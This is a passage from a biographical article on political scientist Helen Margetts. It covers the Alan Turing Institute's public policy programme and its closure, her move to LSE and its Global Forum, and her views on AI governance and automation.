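The transaction volumes are also less certain than they look. Straub and colleagues argued that errors in their statistical model would matter little because only 99 million of the 965 million transactions came from it. That is true of the total, which is mostly vehicle tax checks. But if most of the 99 million belong to the services that involve decisions, the model accounts for a large part of the 143 million.

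They estimated that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would save about 1,200 years of work annually. The minute is an illustration, since nobody had timed anything. Even if it is right, 1,200 full-time jobs are about a quarter of one per cent of a civil service of 500,000, which is useful but hardly the "huge potential opportunity" of the paper's abstract. (A larger saving per transaction would of course change this, and the study left out local government, the health service and the work of maintaining existing claims.)

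Services changed so often that the team advised government to automate general procedures, such as checking documents, instead of building a system for each service. The team also judged that generative AI, which produces text and images, had medium potential to help with 14 of 20 low-scoring services and high potential to help with one. Whether a task was routine was therefore already a poor guide to what the newest systems could do.

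The study appeared in the same week as a National Audit Office report on the government's use of AI. Horton (2024) reported in *Most government services could be automated with AI* that the auditors found AI was not yet widely used, though 70 per cent of government bodies were piloting or planning uses. According to Microsoft, which sells AI tools to the government, later research from the Institute found that AI could support up to 41 per cent of tasks across the public sector. This neither confirms nor corrects the earlier figure, because the earlier figure is a share of transactions in central government that are mostly routine, while the later one is a share of all public-sector tasks.

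### How outsiders judged the policy work

The EPSRC panel provides the best independent evidence on the programme's influence, although it assessed all of the Institute's policy work, including advice to government from other parts of the Turing. The panel interviewed officials as well as the Institute's staff and partners. It found good examples of work for particular departments and of contributions to training and decisions across Whitehall. Some departments saw the Institute as a trusted adviser. Others told the panel that the Institute wasn't always equipped to help or able to work fast enough, and placing researchers inside departments hadn't solved this. The Institute also had no single process for checking the quality of advice given in its name.

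This supports a more modest claim than LSE's. The Institute had access to government and some departments valued its advice, but the panel didn't trace any law or major policy to it.

### Change of direction and closure

The panel's review, published in spring 2024, was mainly about how the Institute was run. Each board member could veto decisions. This arrangement dated from the founding universities' original investment, though the universities no longer provided core funding. The panel recommended at least £15 million a year of core public money, on condition that the Institute had new governance, a clearer strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a financial plan. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), EPSRC's parent body, agreed a five-year package of £100 million that year.

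The Turing 2.0 strategy organised research around defence and national security, the environment, and health. Public policy was not one of the three, which left Margetts's programme at risk once the Institute began cutting projects. The panel supported the tighter focus, but called the connection with policy and the practice of placing staff in government departments very valuable, and expected both to become more important. It asked the government to say clearly whether advice should be one of the Institute's main roles.

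At the end of 2024, 93 members of staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in the Institute's leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the Institute would continue only 22 of its 104 projects. These cuts were under way before ministers intervened publicly.

The BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reports that Margetts and Dorobantu left in July but gives no reason.

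By 7 July the press was reporting a letter to the Institute's chair from Peter Kyle, the technology secretary. He wanted the Institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (AI that Britain controls itself) first, and to appoint leaders with relevant experience. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reported that other work would have to be "reoriented" to support these priorities. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* added that future government investment would depend on delivering his vision. Kyle called AI critical to national security. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) quoted the letter's argument that a body so reliant on public money had to give citizens value for it.

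The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, went further that month, saying that the Institute should be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). In August, staff complained anonymously to the Charity Commission about the leadership's spending and a "toxic internal culture", and warned that losing the government grant could cause the Institute to collapse. The Institute agreed to do more defence work, while continuing health and environmental projects that suited the government or private funders.

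On 3 September, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government made of the potential closure of the Public Policy Programme, "as suggested by the recent departure of both co-directors", and of its effect on the Institute's charitable mission. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation the next day. At a staff meeting afterwards, senior managers allegedly said that ministers had no interest in digital society and policy, according to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025). If they did say this, it is the most direct explanation anyone has offered for what happened to the programme, but the account is second-hand and describes only what managers thought ministers wanted.

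Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, told Times Higher Education that some defence work was welcome but that making it almost the Institute's only field was a perversion of its original mission. He thought the country needed a body to give dispassionate advice on the ethical use of AI. Harin Sellahewa, a professor of computing at the University of Buckingham, said in the BBC's *Head of UK's Turing AI Institute resigns after funding threat* that with such a narrow focus, people might stop seeing the Turing as the national institute for AI.

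Lord Vallance, a science minister, answered the Lords question on 19 September without mentioning the programme. He said that the Institute had begun consulting on fewer projects after the 2024 review, that it was independent and that it was handling the matter internally (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Independence is a weak answer because the technology secretary had just made funding conditional on a change of direction. The review also does not explain why the Institute lost this programme, since the panel had expected policy work to matter more.

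Vallance had defended the government's position more fully in another answer a day earlier, according to Parallel Parliament. He said the Institute still needed to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model, and that the reforms would build on its strengths. That is a fair reason to cut some of its work. There was also a case for cutting policy research in particular, because Kyle wanted the Institute to do work that a single university couldn't or wouldn't do. Margetts, Dorobantu and Ostmann were all at LSE by March 2026, which suggests that a university could take on at least some of the policy research.

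The Institute launched its new research programme in October 2025, covering defence, national security, health and the environment. By then it had closed, completed or spun out 78 projects. Girolami said that the Institute wanted to put AI "in the hands of our public servants" and boost productivity. Those aims had been much of the purpose of the programme Margetts ran.

UKRI published another review in April 2026. The reviewers found scientific excellence and strong foundations, but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. They recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and wanted the Institute to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny. By then, the research menu on the Institute's website listed defence, the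 environment, health and fundamental research. The Public Policy Programme's old pages were still online, but the list of impacts there ended in February 2025.

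## The London School of Economics from 2025, views on AI, and honours

Margetts took sabbatical leave from Oxford for the academic year 2025–26 and spent time at LSE, where she had studied for her master's degree and doctorate. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, she was Visiting Professor and Senior Adviser in LSE's Data Science Institute (DSI), working on "a vision for AI and the social sciences". On 16 September 2025, LSE announced that Cosmina Dorobantu had joined the DSI as Professor in Practice and would take a leading part in shaping a new Global Institute for Technology and Society, with help from Margetts and others.

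Nine months later, on 22 June 2026, LSE announced that it had appointed Margetts, previously an adviser, as Professor of Political Science and Public Policy in its Department of Government and director of the DSI, with Dorobantu as co-director. Margetts keeps a link with Oxford as a Senior Research Fellow of Mansfield College.

### The planned Global Institute

Margetts's main task is to turn the DSI into the Global Institute. LSE wants its researchers to influence what AI systems can do, shape the technology's effects on society, and use AI for discoveries in the social sciences. The first aim goes furthest beyond the Turing programme, which mostly helped public bodies use and regulate AI. A handful of companies decide how to build the most capable models, and LSE didn't explain in its announcement why those companies would listen to its researchers.

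Dorobantu and Margetts (2025), in *Why AI needs social science*, a blog post of 29 September, argued that social science should shape AI alongside computer science because AI has humans at its centre. They also thought AI could transform social science as it had the natural sciences. LSE's *AI, technology and society* (2025), for a public event that November at which both spoke, added the argument that the most sophisticated models learn from trillions of fragments of human communication and that the results then change how people live and work. This is a good reason to study AI's effects, but weaker support for the claim that social scientists can improve the models, which needs examples.

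Margetts co-authored a paper in the journal *Science* on political persuasion. Kobi Hackenburg, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Ben Tappin of LSE led the work. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 AI models. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and checked nearly half a million of the models' claims.

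The chatbots were most persuasive when their arguments were full of facts and evidence, but the more they relied on this, the less accurate they tended to be. Extra training for persuasion made some models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and certain prompts made them 27 per cent more so. Giving the model personal information about the user mattered much less, and so did making the model bigger. Developers would want to know this, and it took experiments on people to find it out. (The researchers cautioned that outside an experiment, few people may sit through long conversations packed with information.)

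Larry Kramer, LSE's president, went further in an interview that August, The Korea Times' *LSE says global challenges in AI era demand stronger social sciences* (2026), saying that all the important issues around AI "are social science problems". Dorobantu and Margetts's claim that AI needs both kinds of science is easier to defend, because much of the work of checking whether a model does what its developers intended is technical.

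The institute may also find it harder than the Turing programme did to keep its distance from AI companies. Margetts had written that the programme took money only from public sources. At LSE, all students have access to Claude under an agreement with Anthropic, all staff can use Microsoft's Copilot, and in August the School was discussing a similar partnership with Google DeepMind. Kramer thought that its best collaborations might well be with industry. Access to software is not research funding, but an institute that studies these companies' products should say who pays for it, and LSE didn't do so in June.

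On 25 March 2026 LSE (2026) announced that two more of Margetts's Turing colleagues, Florian Ostmann and Chris Thomas, had followed her to the DSI as policy fellows. Thomas had led a project at the Turing on how ready regulators were for AI. They were to expand the DSI's work on AI governance, with an emphasis on building policymakers' expertise. In July Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, became a visiting professor. Shah also sits on the board of the National Audit Office, which commissioned Margetts's website studies, according to LSE's *Hetan Shah, Chief Executive of the British Academy, joins DSI* (2026).

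The Global Institute had probably not opened by the end of November 2026. The Korea Times reported in late August that LSE was still "preparing to launch" it, and called it the Global Institute for Future Technologies and Society. In late November LSE still described the DSI, under its old name, as the School's hub for data science and AI.

### The Global Forum

The new institute's main public event is the annual Global Forum on AI and the Social Sciences, led by Dorobantu and Margetts. Early in 2026 LSE (2026) announced a $2 million grant for the forum from the MacArthur Foundation, an American philanthropy. The forum first met on 16 and 17 September 2026 to discuss AI and labour markets, in partnership with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work. Attendance was by invitation, but LSE streamed parts of the meeting.

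The programme of LSE's *Global Forum 2026* (2026) covered how many jobs AI might affect and how it changes the quality of the jobs that remain. Margetts held a public conversation with Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist. On the second day, speakers discussed what governments could do, including retraining, welfare and tax changes, and regulation. Trade unionists from several parts of the world had their own session.

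LSE first planned for the forum to have a Commitment Charter, in which policymakers, funders, companies and researchers would pledge to work together. Conferences are hard to judge by their results, but outsiders could have checked this charter. *About the Global Forum 2026* (2026), LSE's later description, does not mention a charter. LSE instead invites organisations to use the forum to publish research, release data or announce funding, which is a smaller commitment.

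LSE also planned three assessments of the evidence, on the number of jobs, their quality and the policy options. At the end of November, LSE's *Global Forum for AI and the Social Sciences* listed reports on the first two subjects, both with Margetts and Dorobantu among the authors. It did not list one on policy options.

### Tasks, access and responsibility

Margetts set out her own views most fully in the interview with Pearson, which *The Political Quarterly* published on 26 September 2025. Asked whether AI in public services would lead to job losses, she said that of course it could, but the effect was usually long-term. She thought parts of people's jobs were much more likely to disappear than whole jobs. Doctors and nurses, for instance, spend much of their time on paperwork, which they didn't train to do and aren't necessarily good at.

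This is convincing for hospitals, where there are always more patients to see, but less reassuring for an office that processes a fixed number of applications. If software takes over a fifth of the work of ten clerks, eight clerks can do the rest, even though no job has been fully automated. Margetts accepted that workers with lower incomes and fewer skills were less likely to be retrained for other work.

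She had applied the same idea to government in LabourList's *From passports to policymaking* (2025), a sponsored article from August. It names no authors, but Margetts (2025) attributed it to herself and Dorobantu on Bluesky. They advised officials to stop trying to automate whole processes, because such projects were often poorly designed and provoked a public backlash. They recommended treating a passport application as a series of "micro-transactions", such as checking the photograph, and automating those.

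The advice is sensible, but the figures in the article don't measure what it recommends. Dorobantu and Margetts wrote that central government completes about a billion micro-transactions a year, of which 120 million have very high potential for automation. These numbers evidently come from the 84 per cent study, since 84 per cent of 143 million is 120 million. But that study defined a transaction as one complete use of a service, which involved several tasks, and nobody had counted the small steps.

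Margetts stressed inequity more than any other harm. She told Pearson that people with digital skills, good connections and enough money for the best models tend to see AI as an opportunity, while people with low incomes or poor digital access are more likely to view every use of it negatively. In the August article she and Dorobantu cited growing survey evidence for this, and asked the government to coordinate its plans for digital inclusion and AI. The people who worry about AI aren't necessarily those who will lose out from it, but their worry still matters, because people who distrust an AI service may avoid it and miss something they are entitled to.

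She was also concerned that AI spreads responsibility across many organisations. She asked who would be responsible if a chatbot on her phone gave her bad legal advice: the company that developed the chatbot, the one that deployed it, the one that built the underlying language model, or somebody else in the supply chain. Nearly a hundred British regulators had to deal with questions like this.

Britain leaves AI mainly to each sector's regulator, while the European Union has a single AI Act. Margetts wanted a combination of the two, because AI affects every part of society but has distinct implications in each. Her chatbot example supports this. A legal regulator can pursue a law firm that offers bad automated advice, but the company that trained the model also supplies hospitals and banks, and it makes little sense for each sector's regulator to investigate the same model separately. A combined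 system is most likely to have problems when a central body and a sector regulator disagree, and she didn't say who should decide in that case.

### Utopia and dystopia

When Pearson asked what Alan Turing would have made of modern AI, Margetts said that he would have been pleased by the interest but would have seen a lot of hype. She said he would have found some of the wilder talk of utopia and dystopia "completely muddying", and would probably have liked to see more AI aimed at explicit problems, as his own work on the Enigma code was. She was presumably giving her own view as well. Turing's own remarks do not entirely fit this view, since he suggested in a 1951 talk that thinking machines would at some stage take control.

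Margetts had criticised extreme views before. In remarks published with her 2020 prize on Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's page *Prof. Dr. Helen Margetts*, she complained that political scientists had swung from treating digital technology as a neutral tool to blaming it for the end of democracy. She told Pearson that people who blame social media for everything overlook failing institutions and come to feel that nothing can be done.

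None of this shows whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction. She didn't mention the question to Pearson or say which discussions she found too wild. In February 2025 she had praised a panel on the science of AI safety that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns of catastrophic risks, so she doesn't seem to dismiss the field. A year later, in LSE's announcement of the forum, she said that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people's understanding of their social and economic consequences.

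### Is machine learning less "algorithmic" than bureaucracy?

Margetts also told Pearson that she disliked the phrase "algorithmic governance". She argued that bureaucracy is itself an algorithm, because it is a set of rules for how an organisation behaves. Early computer systems used similar rules, of the form "if this then do that". Machine learning instead finds patterns in data. For example, a system that advises on bail uses past cases to estimate how likely somebody is to reoffend. She called this more inductive than deductive, and concluded that government that relies on machine learning is less algorithmic than it was.

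This is wrong in the ordinary computing sense of "algorithm", which is a finite series of exact steps for turning an input into an output, no matter who chose the steps or how. One bail program might use a rule that an official wrote, refusing bail to anybody who has missed two court hearings. Another might give each defendant a score, adding 0.8 for every missed hearing and subtracting 0.03 for every year of age. A training program, rather than a person, set those numbers by adjusting them until the scores fitted past cases as well as possible. But both the training and the scoring follow algorithms. The induction happens during training, and scoring a new defendant afterwards is arithmetic that a clerk could do with a pencil.

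Real bureaucracies often don't work like algorithms. Officials have to judge what counts as a good excuse or a reasonable delay, and two officials may judge differently. Margetts had told Pearson a few minutes earlier that large bureaucracies quite often do irrational things, which is hard to reconcile with calling them algorithms.

Her point is much stronger if "algorithmic" is replaced with "rule-based". A defendant who is refused bail under a written rule can read it, argue that it doesn't apply, or campaign to change it. It is harder to challenge a number learned in training, especially when the model has billions of them. But the contrast is less clear than she made it sound. Anyone can read the simple score above, while decades of amendments can make hand-written benefits software so complicated that hardly anybody understands it. An estimate of risk also doesn't determine what to do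 about it. Somebody has to choose the score above which a court should refuse bail, and that is itself an "if this then do that" rule.

### The next book, advisory posts and honours

In June 2026 Margetts was finishing her seventh book, *AI and Digital Era Governance*, about how digital change shapes what governments can do, their position in society and their ability to meet outside challenges. An older LSE profile, *Professor Helen Margetts OBE FBA*, lists a forthcoming Oxford University Press book, *Data Science, AI and the Third Wave of Digital Governance*, probably the same book under an earlier title.

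She served on the Home Office Scientific Advisory Council from 2019 to 2026 and joined the United Nations Committee of Experts on Public Administration in 2025. In a statement of interests for the Oxford Internet Institute, written while she was still at the Turing, she said that she sat on the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of data and AI, and received an honorarium for it. The Oxford institute's newer list of her public service doesn't include this post, so she has probably left the board.

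Most of her honours came between 2018 and 2020, when the Turing programme was new, so they mainly reward her earlier work on government, politics and the internet. The Academy of Social Sciences had elected her a fellow in 2011. The Technical University of Munich gave her the Friedrich Schiedel Prize in 2018 for research and research leadership in politics and technology. She received an OBE, a British state honour, in the 2019 New Year Honours for services to social and political science.

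That spring she spent time in Washington as the Library of Congress's Kluge chair in technology and society, a temporary post. In July 2019 she became a fellow of the British Academy, which lists her subjects as politics, sociology, and media, performance and communications. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf awarded her the Meyer-Struckmann Prize in 2020 for outstanding research on digitisation and democracy.
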